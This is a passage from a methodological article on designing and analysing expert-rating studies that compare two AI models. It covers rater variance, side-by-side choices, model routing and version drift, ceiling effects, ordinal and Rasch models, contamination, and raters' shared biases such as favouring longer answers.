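- using one judge instead of three would increase it by 106%

Kishore used simulated data and reached a similar conclusion about repeats. Running the same model with the same instructions five times raised the generalisability coefficient only from 0.74 to 0.78. Four ratings from two models and two wordings gave 0.88, compared with 0.84 from one model and four wordings.

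More capable judges may not agree more closely. In a follow-up analysis by Messing, the item-by-judge interaction accounted for 23.8% of the variance with the original panel and 60.6% with a panel of three leading closed models. A D study for one panel of language models may therefore be wrong for another, even with the same items.

Messing's components have a more serious limitation for planning a comparison of GPT-4 and GPT-5. As Messing acknowledges, the analysis leaves out the model-by-rater interaction. The test shows how well a panel measures a single safety rate, but comparing two models requires an estimate of how much the gap between them varies from judge to judge.

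### Scores or side-by-side choices

A rater can read the two models' answers side by side and pick the better one instead of scoring each. The rater's severity then can't affect the result, because a harsh rater still has to choose. This method also works when both answers would get a 5, so it is useful for comparing two strong models.

The main drawback of side-by-side choices is that they don't record how much better the chosen answer was. Suppose GPT-5 is better by 0.5 points on 60% of items and worse by 1 point on the other 40%. It would win the comparison 60 to 40, but its mean score would be 0.1 points lower than GPT-4's. A hospital also can't use these choices to determine whether either answer is good enough to send to a patient.

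Switching to choices doesn't remove the error from raters and items. Suppose GPT-5 wins 60% of comparisons overall, and the standard deviation of its win rate is 15 percentage points between raters and 20 between items. With 30 items and 12 raters, the standard error is about 6 points, so the result is only 1.6 standard errors from an even split. An analyst who treated the 360 choices as independent would get a standard error of 2.6 points and report a clear win.

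GDPval is one of the largest studies in which professionals choose between outputs side by side. It covers 44 occupations, and its published set has 220 tasks, such as preparing a spreadsheet or a legal document. For each task, Patwardhan and colleagues collected three outputs from each model and had three experts judge each output against a human professional's work, which gives 1,980 comparisons per model.

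GPT-4o's work beat the human's 12.5% of the time, and GPT-5's did so 39.0% of the time. The experts compared each model with a person, not the models with each other, so the 26.5-point difference is an indirect measure of the gap. It is still large, since its standard error would be at most about 4 points even if all nine comparisons on a task always had the same result, leaving only 220 independent results per model. The graders came from 44 occupations, so one person's taste can't have had much influence.

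Two experts who judged the same output agreed 70.8% of the time, counting a tie as half agreement if the other expert chose a side. This figure is not corrected for chance agreement, which depends on how often the model wins. Ignoring ties, two experts who chose GPT-4o's work at random 12.5% of the time would agree on 78% of outputs, because both would usually choose the human's. At GPT-5's win rate of 39.0%, chance agreement would be only 52%. Patwardhan and colleagues did find that agreement was highest for the weakest models, and attributed this to those models' work being easier to tell from a human's.

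The researchers also showed other experts some of the comparisons that GPT-5 had lost. In 23% of these new ratings, the expert preferred GPT-5's work. This shows that a single expert's choice is weak evidence about a single piece of work. It doesn't show that GPT-5's win rate was too low, because the researchers didn't recheck its wins in the same way, and some of those would presumably have turned into losses.

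In Messing's simulations of language-model judges, scores and choices ranked items about equally well if the judges were well calibrated and the scale had at least seven points. Choices were more robust when the scale had only three to five points or the judges used it differently, but they cost about three times as much. Most of the expert comparisons in the earlier sections used scales of four to six points, which is some reason to consider choices. But the simulations weren't about people, and a specialist who has already read both answers needs little extra time to choose between them.

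The best option for comparing two models may be to collect both scores and choices. Each expert can finish scoring the two answers separately, then see them together and choose one. The scores give the size of the gap, and the choices help check whether a small gap is due to a coarse scale.

### Collecting the ratings

The same raters should score both models, so that their severity cancels out of the gap. If each model had a separate panel of twelve raters, and the severity variance were 0.30 as before, the standard error of the design with 30 items and 12 raters would rise from 0.25 to 0.33, even though the study would use twice as many raters.

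Raters shouldn't know which model wrote an answer, since they may expect the newer one to be better. Removing the models' names may not be enough. Patwardhan and colleagues took the names out of the files, but OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes called itself Grok. The team left the style alone because it is part of the work being judged. Researchers can ask the experts afterwards to guess which model wrote each answer. If the experts guess much better than chance, the study was not really blind, and the analyst can check whether the gap is larger among those who guessed well.

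Researchers should randomise the order of the answers separately for each rater, so that any drift in severity affects both models about equally. In a side-by-side comparison, they also have to randomise which answer comes first. Messing found that language-model judges chose the second answer 66% of the time, so a model that always came second would have had a large, undeserved lead.

Every rater needs an identifier that stays the same across all items. It can be a code such as R07, so it need not reveal anyone's name. Pandita and colleagues point out that public datasets often leave these identifiers out, and without them nobody can estimate how much raters differ in their preference for one model. A useful data file has one row per score:

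```
rater, item, output, model, version, order, date, criterion, score
R07, case12, case12-b1, GPT-5, gpt-5-2025-08-07, 14, 2026-01-20, accuracy, 4
R07, case12, case12-a1, GPT-4, gpt-4-0613, 31, 2026-01-20, accuracy, 3
```

An analyst can use this file to calculate each rater's gap, each item's gap and the variance components, and to check whether scores drifted over time. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, recommends explicit statistical models for AI evaluation, partly because they can divide the variance into its sources. Other researchers can fit such models to published results only if the individual scores are available.

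Researchers should publish the outputs as well, unless they contain private information. Companies update and withdraw their models, so Kishore advises recording the exact version and date of access, and archiving the raw outputs. A new panel can then rate the original texts to test whether other experts find the same gap, even after the models are unavailable.

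## When outputs and rating scales break the assumptions

The error formula assumes that a model stays the same while researchers collect its outputs, and recording the model's exact version is useful only if it does. The usual analysis also assumes that both models' scores vary by similar amounts, that the steps on the rating scale are equal, and that the items are roughly a random sample. AI outputs and five-point scales can break any of these assumptions. When they do, the estimated gap may be too wide or too narrow, and its standard error is often too small.

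### One name for several systems

The theory accounts for ordinary variation between outputs with a term in its formula. *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026), a study of how models analyse customer comments, found that answers varied from run to run even when the prompt, documents and settings were fixed.

A more serious problem is that one name can cover several models, as GPT-5 does in ChatGPT, where a router chooses between them. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) calls the fast model gpt-5-main and the slower one gpt-5-thinking. A mini version of each takes over once a user reaches the usage limit. The system card reports accuracy without web access on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, for some of these models and for GPT-4o, which answered 44% correctly.

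| Model behind the name GPT-5 | Correct answers | Gap from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 11 points |
| gpt-5-main | 46% | 2 points |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | −22 points |

A researcher who pastes questions into GPT-5 all afternoon could start with one model and finish with another. If gpt-5-thinking answered three quarters of the questions and its mini version answered the rest, GPT-5's lead over GPT-4o would be about 3 points instead of 11.

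The system can also change between studies. OpenAI continuously trains the router on signals such as which answers people prefer and when they switch models, so the same question may go to a different model a month later. In December 2025, Gizmodo reported that OpenAI had stopped automatically switching users on its free and cheaper Go plans to the reasoning model. In *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI announced a new version of that model for ordinary chats but left the version in Work and Codex unchanged, so two different systems had the same name on the same day.

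These changes can move the gap in either direction. If the router sends some items to one model and some to another, the extra variation appears between items, and the standard error includes at least part of it. But if researchers collect every output on one day from one account, all the outputs come from that day's system, and the ratings can't show how another day's outputs would have scored.

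Researchers making a claim about a particular model can request a dated version through the developer interface. Those making a claim about ChatGPT as people use it need outputs from several days and accounts, with both products sampled each day. The error formula then gains a model-by-day interaction term, 2 × model-by-day / number of days, which adding items or raters doesn't reduce.

### Three rounds of answers about HPV

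A shift affecting a whole batch seems to have occurred in *Evaluation and comparison of large language model responses to patient questions*, the human papillomavirus (HPV) study in which which model led depended on the round. In each round, the researchers asked ChatGPT-5.5 Instant and DeepSeek-V3 the same 15 patient questions in new conversations. Five gynaecologists scored every answer on five criteria, for a total of 5 to 25.

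If the study had used one answer per question, it could have paired any of the three ChatGPT rounds with any of the three DeepSeek rounds. The table shows ChatGPT's lead for each pairing, with mean totals in brackets.

| | DeepSeek round 1 (21.61) | DeepSeek round 2 (19.39) | DeepSeek round 3 (21.11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT round 1 (21.39) | −0.22 | 2.00 | 0.28 |
| ChatGPT round 2 (21.79) | 0.18 | 2.40 | 0.68 |
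| ChatGPT round 3 (21.57) | −0.04 | 2.18 | 0.46 |

The gap over all three rounds is 0.88 points, or 0.18 per criterion. None of the nine smaller studies would have come very close to that figure. Six would have found a smaller gap or none, and three would have found a gap more than twice as large.

DeepSeek's second round is too low for chance to explain. The variance between DeepSeek's three answers to the same question averages 0.132 on the 1-to-5 scale. If the answers were independent, the round means, each based on 15 answers, would have a standard deviation of about √(0.132 / 15) = 0.09 points. The standard deviation of the three round means is 0.23. An F test on the published figures suggests that chance would produce differences this large in fewer than one in a thousand studies.

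The gynaecologists' poor agreement about individual answers (single-expert ICCs of 0.13 to 0.22) doesn't explain the dip either. Each round's mean is based on 75 assessments, and the same five people scored every round. If they had become stricter in the second round, ChatGPT's scores should have fallen too, but ChatGPT scored highest in that round.

DeepSeek's system may have changed during the collection period, 15 to 30 May 2026, but the researchers note that they couldn't check. ChatGPT's model did change during that period. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update to GPT-5.5 Instant on 28 May altered its style. ChatGPT's three means are almost equal, so either the update had little effect on the scores or most of the answers came before it. OpenAI also says that GPT-5.5 Instant can pass a request to the Thinking model, and that ChatGPT may not show this when the reasoning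 is brief.

The study's 95% interval for the gap per criterion, 0.04 to 0.31, comes from resampling the questions. Every resample contains all three rounds, so the interval doesn't account for variation between rounds. If any new round could bring a shift like DeepSeek's, that variation alone would give the gap a standard error of about 0.14, and a lead of 0.18 would be 1.3 standard errors from zero. Three rounds are too few to estimate the variation well, but the result is reason to doubt that ChatGPT's lead would hold on other days.

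Output variance also depends on the item. In *BBOWP-Bench* (2026), models turn a word problem into a formal optimisation problem. GPT-5.2's scores on one task had a standard deviation of 0.0 over three attempts when the description was clear, and about 0.28 when it omitted more detail. A pilot with carefully written prompts may therefore underestimate the variation ordinary users would see.

### When one model varies more than the other

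The variance between ChatGPT's answers to the same HPV question averages 0.047, about a third of DeepSeek's 0.132. (Both figures include a little noise from the raters.) When the variances are unequal, separate terms for each model replace the factor of 2 in the error formula:

error variance for one model = model-by-item / nᵢ + output / (nᵢ nₒ) + model-by-rater / nᵣ + residual / (nᵢ nₒ nᵣ)

error variance of the gap = error variance for the new model + error variance for the old model

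If an analyst uses the average output variance, 0.090, for both models, the output part of the standard error is 0.045 for each model's mean over 45 answers. Using each model's own variance gives 0.032 for ChatGPT and 0.054 for DeepSeek. The average therefore overstates the uncertainty in ChatGPT's score and understates it in DeepSeek's.

Using the average output variance for both models doesn't change the standard error of the gap here, because both models have the same number of outputs. The standard error would be wrong if the numbers differed, which can easily happen when a company has withdrawn the old model and only one archived answer per question survives. If the archived model's answers varied as much as DeepSeek's, and researchers had three new answers per question from a model as steady as ChatGPT, using the average would understate the output part of the gap's standard error by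 about 10%.

Rast and Clayson point out that extra measurements don't help equally when variances differ, so researchers planning a D study should consider where to add them. For the HPV study, the best split of 90 answers would be about 34 from ChatGPT and 56 from DeepSeek. Compared with 45 from each, that split would reduce the part of the gap's error variance that comes from outputs by only 6%, so equal numbers are fine.

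Much of the difference between the models comes from DeepSeek's bad round. After removing each round's overall shift, the variances are 0.049 and 0.083. With only 15 questions, that difference could be due to chance.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence of unequal variances. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, they ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems, and an automatic judge marked every program pass or fail. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 54% of the time and its successor, Gemini 3 Flash, 81%. The variance between runs fell from 0.087 to 0.064, and the variance between problems from 0.163 to 0.090.

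This is partly arithmetic, since pass/fail results must vary less as the pass rate approaches 100%. However, a model with more consistent results isn't always better. Qwen-Turbo had the smallest variance between runs (0.011) but passed only 35% of the time, mostly because it failed the same problems on every attempt.

The variances between problems include difficulty that both models share. This shared difficulty cancels in the gap, so the variances should not go into the gap formula unadjusted. Zhou and colleagues calculate that unlimited repeated runs would narrow the confidence interval by at most 23%, but that limit applies to one model's score. Without the shared difficulty, output variance makes up more of the remaining error, so repeats can help more when estimating a gap.

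The HPV figures also give a rough idea of how much a model's score depends on the particular question and attempt, which Georgiou's comparison couldn't estimate. ChatGPT's lead has a variance of 0.080 across the 15 questions. Variation between outputs accounts for (0.049 + 0.083) / 3 = 0.044 of this, leaving 0.036 for lasting differences between questions. In a study with one answer per question, the variance would be 0.036 + 0.047 + 0.132 = 0.215, which gives a standard deviation of √(0.215 / 2) = 0.33 points for each model.

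The spread between Georgiou's five domains gave the same figure, which was high enough to cast doubt on the lesson-plan and ethics results. This adds only a little evidence, because short answers to patients are a weak guide to lesson plans.

### Reliable scores with no room at the top

A scale that stops at 5 can't show that one excellent answer is better than another. If GPT-4 already averages 4.8, GPT-5 can lead by at most 0.2 points, however good it is. The scores also bunch together at the top, so the standard error is small and the narrow gap looks precisely measured.

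In *Benchmarking publicly accessible large language models for high-myopia multiple-choice question generation* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), five models scored close to the top of the scale. Each model wrote 60 exam questions about severe short-sightedness, and two ophthalmologists scored them without knowing which model wrote each one. For content rigour, the median and both quartiles were 5 for every model. The models did not differ significantly (p = 0.164), yet the single-rater ICC was 0.870.

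The experts could agree this well because a few questions were clearly worse than the rest. Suppose both gave a 5 to 270 of the 300 questions and a 4 to another 24, and split between 4 and 5 on the remaining six. The ICC would be about 0.88. Such ratings reliably identify flawed questions, but they can't rank the 270 that got full marks.

Medians also hide the flaws, because a model's median stays at 5 even if 29 of its 60 questions score lower. Kimi K2.5 and Doubao each marked a wrong answer as correct in three questions, while ChatGPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 never did. The experts considered between 78.3% (Doubao) and 91.7% (ChatGPT-5.4) of each model's questions usable without changes.

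These differences don't prove that ChatGPT-5.4 is better. Three errors against none in 60 questions could easily be chance, and the test of overall usability across the five models gave p = 0.062. The study can't establish whether the models differ in rigour, and a higher ICC would not have changed that.

The models did differ on the quality of the wrong answer options, where fewer scores were at the top of the scale. The median was 4 for Kimi K2.5, 4.5 for Doubao and 5 for the other three models (p < 0.001). If most scores in a pilot are at the top of the scale, researchers can choose harder tasks, use stricter criteria or count specific errors. They should make these changes before the main study, because no analysis can recover differences that the scale didn't let raters record.

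### When a step from 4 to 5 is worth more

Averaging scores assumes that the steps are equal. Stanford AIMS Lab considers this usually defensible for scales with at least five roughly even categories. The alternative is an ordinal threshold model, which uses only the order of the scores. It assumes that each output has an underlying quality and that each rater has a set of cut-offs, such as the quality needed for a 4. The probability of a score of at least k is

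P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + e^−(quality − cut-off for k))

In the invented example below, GPT-4's quality is 0 and GPT-5's is 1. The severe rater's cut-offs for scores of 2, 3, 4 and 5 are −2.5, −1, 0.5 and 2, and each of the lenient rater's cut-offs is three units lower.

| Rater | GPT-4, expected score | GPT-5, expected score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 3.15 | 3.74 | 0.59 |
| Lenient | 4.63 | 4.84 | 0.21 |

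Both raters see the same difference in quality, but the lenient rater has less room to record it. Severity therefore no longer cancels out of the gap. An analyst who averages the scores would find a model-by-rater interaction and might conclude that the severe rater particularly favours GPT-5. The ordinal model would correctly give both raters the same gap of 1, so the odds of reaching any given score are 2.7 times as high for GPT-5 as for GPT-4.

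In R, the package ordinal fits this kind of model with much the same command as before:

```
clmm(factor(score) ~ c + (c | rater) + (c | item),
     data = ratings)
```

The ordinal model and the averages often give the same ranking of GPT-4 and GPT-5. An analyst can check this without fitting the ordinal model by comparing the share of each system's scores at or above each level. If GPT-5's share is at least as large as GPT-4's for scores of 5, for scores of 4 or more, and so on down the scale, then GPT-4 can't come out ahead, whatever step sizes the analyst chooses.

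When these shares cross, the leading model can depend on how the scale points are spaced. Suppose GPT-5 always gets a 4, while GPT-4 gets a 5 on 40% of items and a 3 on the rest. GPT-5 leads by 4.0 to 3.8. But if the step from 4 to 5 is worth twice the step from 3 to 4, a 5 counts as 6, and GPT-4 leads by 4.2 to 4.0. Such a reversal is most likely when one model's ratings are steady and the other's vary widely.

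The ordinal model estimates the spacing between rating categories from the ratings, but that spacing doesn't measure how much the difference between categories matters to a hospital. A hospital that needs to avoid bad answers should compare how often each AI model scores 3 or below, whatever average difference the ordinal model estimates.

### Related items and items the model has seen

Related items make the formula's standard error too small. If the gaps for m items on the same topic have a correlation of r with each other, the variance of their average is 1 + (m − 1)r times what the formula gives. With 60 items in 12 topics of five and a correlation of 0.3, the variance is 2.2 times what the formula gives, so the correct standard error is almost 50% larger. The 60 items then provide about as much information as 27 independent ones.

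Several answers to one question are related in the same way. The HPV researchers resampled whole questions for their confidence intervals, but their significance tests treated the 45 pairs of answers as separate. For agreement with guidelines, the test gave p = 0.046 before correction for multiple comparisons, but the 95% interval, −0.01 to 0.33, included zero. The interval is safer to rely on because it accounts for the relation between answers to the same question. *MARO* (2026), a study of question answering over Korean policy reports, follows the statistician Evan Miller's advice to analyse the difference between models on each question and to cluster the standard errors of related questions.

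The items may also be in a model's training data. This usually favours the newer model, because its training data tends to run to a later date. A published case report with the diagnosis at the end could be in GPT-5's training data but not in GPT-4's. If 30% of the cases are like this and memorisation raises GPT-5's rating by one point on each, the measured gap is 0.3 points too wide.

Memorising some cases also adds to the model-by-item variance, so the standard error rises a little. But the standard error measures random error that could favour either model, and memorisation always favours GPT-5. If GPT-5 had memorised every case and gained a point on each, the gap would be one point too wide and the model-by-item variance would not change.

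Stanford AIMS Lab describes tests that find contaminated items by looking for unexpected successes, such as a weak model solving a hard problem. These tests need results from many models, so they are of little use with only two. A comparison of GPT-4 and GPT-5 can include some unpublished items and check whether the gap is smaller on them. If the gap is 0.8 on published items and 0.3 on new ones of the same kind and difficulty, then 0.3 is the better estimate of GPT-5's advantage on items that weren't in its training data.

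Choosing recent items also reduces the risk of contamination. Zhou and colleagues used the 100 newest eligible problems from the programming site LeetCode, though they didn't test for contamination and acknowledge that recency doesn't rule it out. They also note that these problems are a complete set from one period rather than a random sample, so a claim about programming problems in general assumes that later problems will be similar.

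### Tasks that nobody tested

The HPV researchers listed common themes from their clinic, merged those that overlapped and kept 15 questions. These cover the subject well, but each was a single message in Chinese. The study didn't test conversations with follow-up questions, and how much the gap between the models varies across the 15 questions gives no information about the gap in those conversations. ChatGPT's lead could be twice as large in a long conversation, or DeepSeek could be ahead.

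A variance component describes differences only between the kinds of items that researchers sampled. Adding more items of those kinds makes the estimate more precise, but doesn't extend it to other kinds. For example, an estimate from a panel of medical questions with no discharge letters doesn't cover discharge letters, and an estimate from lesson plans with none for young children doesn't cover plans for that age group.

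An analyst who knows how often each kind of task occurs can at least work out how much the missing part matters. Suppose patient questions make up 70% of a hospital's use and GPT-5 leads by 0.6 points on them, while discharge letters make up the other 30% and nobody has tested them. The overall gap is

0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × (gap on letters)

If the gap on letters is between −1 and 1, the overall gap is between 0.12 and 0.72. GPT-4 would have to be 1.4 points better on letters to cancel GPT-5's lead. The hospital may consider that very unlikely, but its reasons would have to come from outside the study. Rating even ten letters from each model would be more informative than rating answers to another hundred patient questions.

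## When raters share the same errors

Adding more raters or more kinds of task doesn't correct a mistake that every rater makes. If all experts give the longer of two answers an extra 0.3 points and GPT-5's answers are always longer, the measured gap is 0.3 points too wide.

Some experts may reward length more than others. The spread between them goes into the model-by-rater component, but their average reward for length goes into the gap itself:

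measured gap = true gap + average preference unrelated to quality + random error

A larger study reduces random error but not the errors raters share, so it can be more misleading. In the invented study with twenty questions and five raters, the gap was 0.6 and the standard error 0.23. Suppose half of that gap arises because the raters all favour longer answers. The 95% interval, 0.14 to 1.06, still contains the true gap of 0.3. With 200 questions, 500 raters and the same measured gap, the standard error falls to 0.06 and the interval runs from 0.49 to 0.71, which excludes the true gap.

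High agreement between raters does not rule out shared errors either. If answers vary in length, a shared preference for long ones makes raters agree more about which answers are best. Suppose the variance between outputs is 0.40 and the error variance is 0.30, which gives an ICC of 0.57. If the shared preference adds 0.20 to the variance between outputs, the ICC rises to 0.67.

### Lawyers and longer answers

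The best evidence on length comes from *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), in which 51 lawyers evaluated work on 30 legal tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote every output and was told to make each analysis excellent, good or intermediate. In side-by-side comparisons, the lawyers chose the output with the higher intended quality 66.9% of the time. That output was also the longer one in 99.3% of comparisons, so the lawyers might have been choosing by length.

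The researchers asked 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 of their earlier pairs again. Claude had rewritten the weaker output in each pair to be longer than the excellent one, which stayed the same. The lawyers' preference for the excellent output fell from 70.3% to 43.7%, and the 95% interval for the drop runs from 11 to 41 percentage points.

Yang and colleagues split the original preference into a part Q for quality and a part L for length. They assume that being longer helps the excellent output as much as being shorter hurts it:

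- before: 50 + Q + L = 70.3
- after: 50 + Q − L = 43.7

Solving these gives 13.3 points for length and 7.0 for everything else, so about 66% of the excellent output's advantage over an even split is associated with length. If the same 13.3 points applied to comparisons of GPT-4 and GPT-5, and GPT-5's answers were always longer, GPT-5 would win about 63% of comparisons even if the two models were equally good.

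The interval for the length part is wide, from 5.7 to 20.5 points, and the new outputs differed from the old ones in more than length. The split overstates the effect of length if Claude filled the extra space with useful analysis, since the lawyers then had good reason to change their minds, and understates it if Claude added padding that annoyed them.

An analyst could easily have missed this effect in the original data. The usual check is whether the preference grows with the difference in length, and it hardly did. The lawyers chose the higher-quality output 64.0% of the time when the word counts were closest and 65.7% when they were furthest apart. They may have responded to which output was longer rather than to how much longer it was. The higher-quality output was nearly always the longer one, so no statistical adjustment could have separated the effects of quality and length, and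 the researchers had to change the outputs.

Asking raters for scores instead of choices may not solve the problem. Other lawyers in the study scored outputs using a detailed checklist for each task, and the output intended to be better scored higher only 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. Scores therefore rose little with length, but they also rose little with the quality that the researchers had tried to create.

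### When the longer answer is better

A strong objection to removing the effect of length is that longer answers are often better. Yang and colleagues point out that good legal work covers exceptions and competing interpretations, which takes words. *General-purpose and medically adapted large language models versus oncologist consensus* (Yaslikaya, Ataş İpek and Erdem Palaz, 2026) reports a similar pattern in 90 videos about cancer immunotherapy. Three oncologists scored the transcripts with DISCERN, a 16-item instrument for judging health information. Longer videos tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.59), possibly because they had time to cover more of the items. That coverage helps a patient who needs to know which side effects are dangerous.

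Suppose doubling an answer's length raises its rating by 0.4 points, of which 0.3 comes from useful content and 0.1 from raters' liking for long answers. GPT-5's answers are twice as long as GPT-4's, and the measured gap is 0.6. Adjusting for length in a regression would subtract the full 0.4 and leave a gap of 0.2, but the true gap is 0.5, because only the 0.1 from raters' liking for length is an error.

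The adjusted gap of 0.2 can still be useful because it estimates how much better GPT-5 would be if both models wrote equally long answers. A hospital with a 200-word limit would want to know this, though it could find out more directly by asking both models for 200 words. If the claim is only that experts prefer GPT-5's answers, the 0.1 due to length isn't an error, because that claim covers any reason for the preference, including length.

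Researchers can separate the effects of padding and content on ratings by having raters compare an answer with a padded copy and, in separate tests, with a truncated copy. *Judging the Judges* (2026) did this with language models as raters. On a scale where positive numbers mean a preference for the padded version, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored +0.40 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored −0.12. Both chose the complete answer over the truncated one every time, so an inability to recognise missing content does not fully explain Gemini's preference for filler.

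The same test would work with experts. Each expert would see only one version of an answer, so that nobody notices the editing. If padded answers score 0.2 points higher than the originals, the panel is rewarding length itself. The filler should resemble GPT-5's extra text, because experts may spot clumsy padding and mark it down.

### Recognising the model's style

Experts may also all expect the newer model to be better, which matters if they can tell which model wrote an answer. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* compared doctors' and a chatbot's answers to questions about medicines. A beginner, an advanced evaluator and an expert each tried to identify the chatbot's 70 answers, and two of them identified all 70 while the third identified 69. Length was an obvious clue, since the median was 186 words for the chatbot and 77 for the doctors.

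The doctors' answers still did better, so longer answers aren't always preferred, and recognising the chatbot didn't make the evaluators favour it. GPT-4's and GPT-5's answers resemble each other more than either model's resemble a busy doctor's, so experts should find them harder to tell apart. But if one model usually writes longer answers or uses more headings, a rater could learn the difference within a few questions.

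Asking experts afterwards to guess which model wrote an answer shows whether blinding failed, but not how much the failure affected the scores. A more direct test is to give the same answer to two groups of experts, telling one that GPT-4 wrote it and the other that GPT-5 did. If the second group scores it 0.2 points higher, the effect of the name is 0.2 points. The researchers should then explain the deception to the experts.

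Formatting and a confident tone could affect every rater in the same way. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions to Claude may have left stylistic signs of quality that lawyers could notice without engaging with the substance. Researchers can test for this by removing headings and bold type from both models' answers, or rewriting firm statements as hedged ones, and having a new group of experts score the results. But as with length, these features can make an answer more useful. A table may help a doctor find a dose quickly, and a firm recommendation is better than a vague one when the evidence is clear.

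### Errors that the whole panel misses

Experts on a panel who read quickly and don't look anything up may all miss the same wrong dose or invented reference. *LLM-assisted medical documentation*, a study in ophthalmology, caught mainly obvious discrepancies. It warns, without measuring a miss rate, that subtler errors could pass a first check, such as recommending a review after six months for a glaucoma patient who needs one after three.

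Missed errors can make the measured gap too small or too large. Suppose a serious error lowers an answer's score by two points whenever an expert notices it. If 20% of GPT-4's answers and 5% of GPT-5's contain one, GPT-5 should lead by 0.30 points from accuracy alone. If experts notice only 40% of the errors, the lead shrinks to 0.12. Now suppose both models make serious errors in 20% of answers, but GPT-5's are more plausible, so experts notice only 40% of them, compared with 80% of GPT-4's. GPT-5 then leads by 0.16 points when there should be no gap.

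Researchers can measure how often a panel misses errors by planting some. They might take forty answers, half from each model, have a pharmacist change one fact in each, and mix them with unaltered answers. If the experts mark down most of GPT-4's altered answers but few of GPT-5's, GPT-5's style is probably making errors harder to notice. Planted errors may be easier or harder to find than real ones, so researchers should copy some from mistakes the models have made.

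A second check is to have people look for errors separately from the scoring, with reference books and enough time. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, two investigators who had no other part in the study did this, but one checked the doctors' answers and the other checked the chatbot's. Any difference in their thoroughness would look like a difference between the doctors and the chatbot. In a comparison of GPT-4 and GPT-5, the same people should check both models' answers.

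Comparing ratings with real outcomes would be better still, if the outcome depends mostly on the quality of the work. Yang and colleagues note that a strong legal brief can lose because of bad facts or an unsympathetic judge, and a weak one can win when the law clearly favors that side. A measure such as whether a program passes hidden tests has fewer of these problems.

### One impression behind every criterion

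A halo effect occurs when a rater's overall impression of an answer influences the score on every criterion. Suppose GPT-5's answers are clearer than GPT-4's but no more accurate. An expert who enjoys reading them might score them a full point higher for clarity and, without checking, 0.4 points higher for accuracy. If all the experts do the same, the study will report a reliable gain in accuracy that doesn't exist.

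High correlations between criteria don't prove that this has happened, because a capable model's answers are often both clear and accurate. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) tried to separate the two explanations by fitting a statistical model that accounts for each essay's overall quality, then measuring how strongly the remaining variation in each rater's scores correlated across criteria. For trained human raters, these correlations were 0.36 and 0.47 on one set of school essays and 0.53 and 0.59 on another.

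Those figures suggest substantial halo even among trained people, but they depend heavily on the method. When Sunkavalli fitted the statistical model to the human scores alone, rather than to human and language-model scores together, the same raters' correlations were between 0.00 and 0.26. Such correlations are therefore a poor basis for comparing halo between studies.

Scoring one criterion at a time seems to help. When Sunkavalli asked six language models to score each criterion in a separate request, the median leftover correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16. Human experts remember what they have read, so separate rounds may help them less. It is safer to give the criteria to different people, for example by having one group score only accuracy and another only clarity.

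### The many-facet Rasch model

Researchers who want to correct for individual raters often use the many-facet Rasch model, which John Michael Linacre introduced in 1989. It belongs to item response theory, a family of statistical models that explain test answers or ratings through hidden quantities such as ability or quality. For neighbouring scores k − 1 and k, the equation is

log [P(score k) / P(score k − 1)] = output quality − criterion difficulty − rater severity − threshold for k

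Criterion difficulty is how hard it is to score well on a given criterion, such as completeness or clarity. The threshold is similar to a cut-off in the ordinal model, but applies to the step between two neighbouring scores. All four quantities are in logits, the units of log odds.

Suppose an answer has a quality of 1.5, the criterion has a difficulty of 0.3 and the threshold for a 5 is 0.9. For a rater with a severity of 0.5, the log-odds of a 5 rather than a 4 are 1.5 − 0.3 − 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.2, so a 5 is e^−0.2 = 0.82 times as likely as a 4. For a lenient rater with a severity of −0.5, the log-odds are 0.8 and a 5 is 2.2 times as likely as a 4. The analyst can estimate the same quality from both raters' scores, even though the lenient rater gives more 5s.

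A G study estimates how much raters vary in severity, while a Rasch analysis also estimates each rater's severity. *Using Multifacet Rasch Analysis to Examine the Effectiveness of Rater Training*, which is about people who assess aircrews, presents this as the main advantage. A trainer can see which rater gave which crew an unexpected score and discuss it with that rater. The difference between the two methods is smaller than it used to be, because an analyst can also use a mixed model to estimate each rater's severity.

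Rasch analysts also check for misfit, meaning ratings far from what the equation predicts. To measure it, they often divide each prediction error by its expected size, square the result and average over a rater's scores. An average near 1 is normal. A value of 2 suggests an erratic rater, and a value far below 1 suggests one whose scores are too predictable, perhaps because of halo.

Analysts can also check whether the thresholds between response options are in order. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, found disordered thresholds when nine language models rated social media comments for features of hate speech. On the question about violence, the models agreed well (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758), but the thresholds between "agree", "strongly agree" and the other options were out of order, so checking agreement alone would have missed the problem with the scale.

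*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) applied the Rasch model to an OpenAI dataset in which 15 trained raters scored summaries of news articles from 1 to 7. The summaries came from 19 sources, including AI models and human writers. The model had separate thresholds for each rater, so it could be used to identify raters who avoided the ends of the scale. One of them, Rater 10, was severe and also gave unusually many middle scores.

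T5 had the highest raw average of the AI systems, but after the adjustment, two models trained with human feedback scored higher than both T5 and the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that some systems had looked strong because lenient raters scored them.

There is reason to be cautious about that explanation. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they read, so their severity should have nearly cancelled out of the raw comparison. The researchers also fitted a separate Rasch model for each source, because they couldn't estimate a single model with the source as a facet. Each rater's severity estimate therefore includes the rater's opinion of that source, so correcting for severity may remove real judgements along with harshness. The researchers describe the work as a proof of concept. More broadly, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) warn in *Can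 We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that AI benchmark data often don't meet the conditions for which standard estimation methods were designed.

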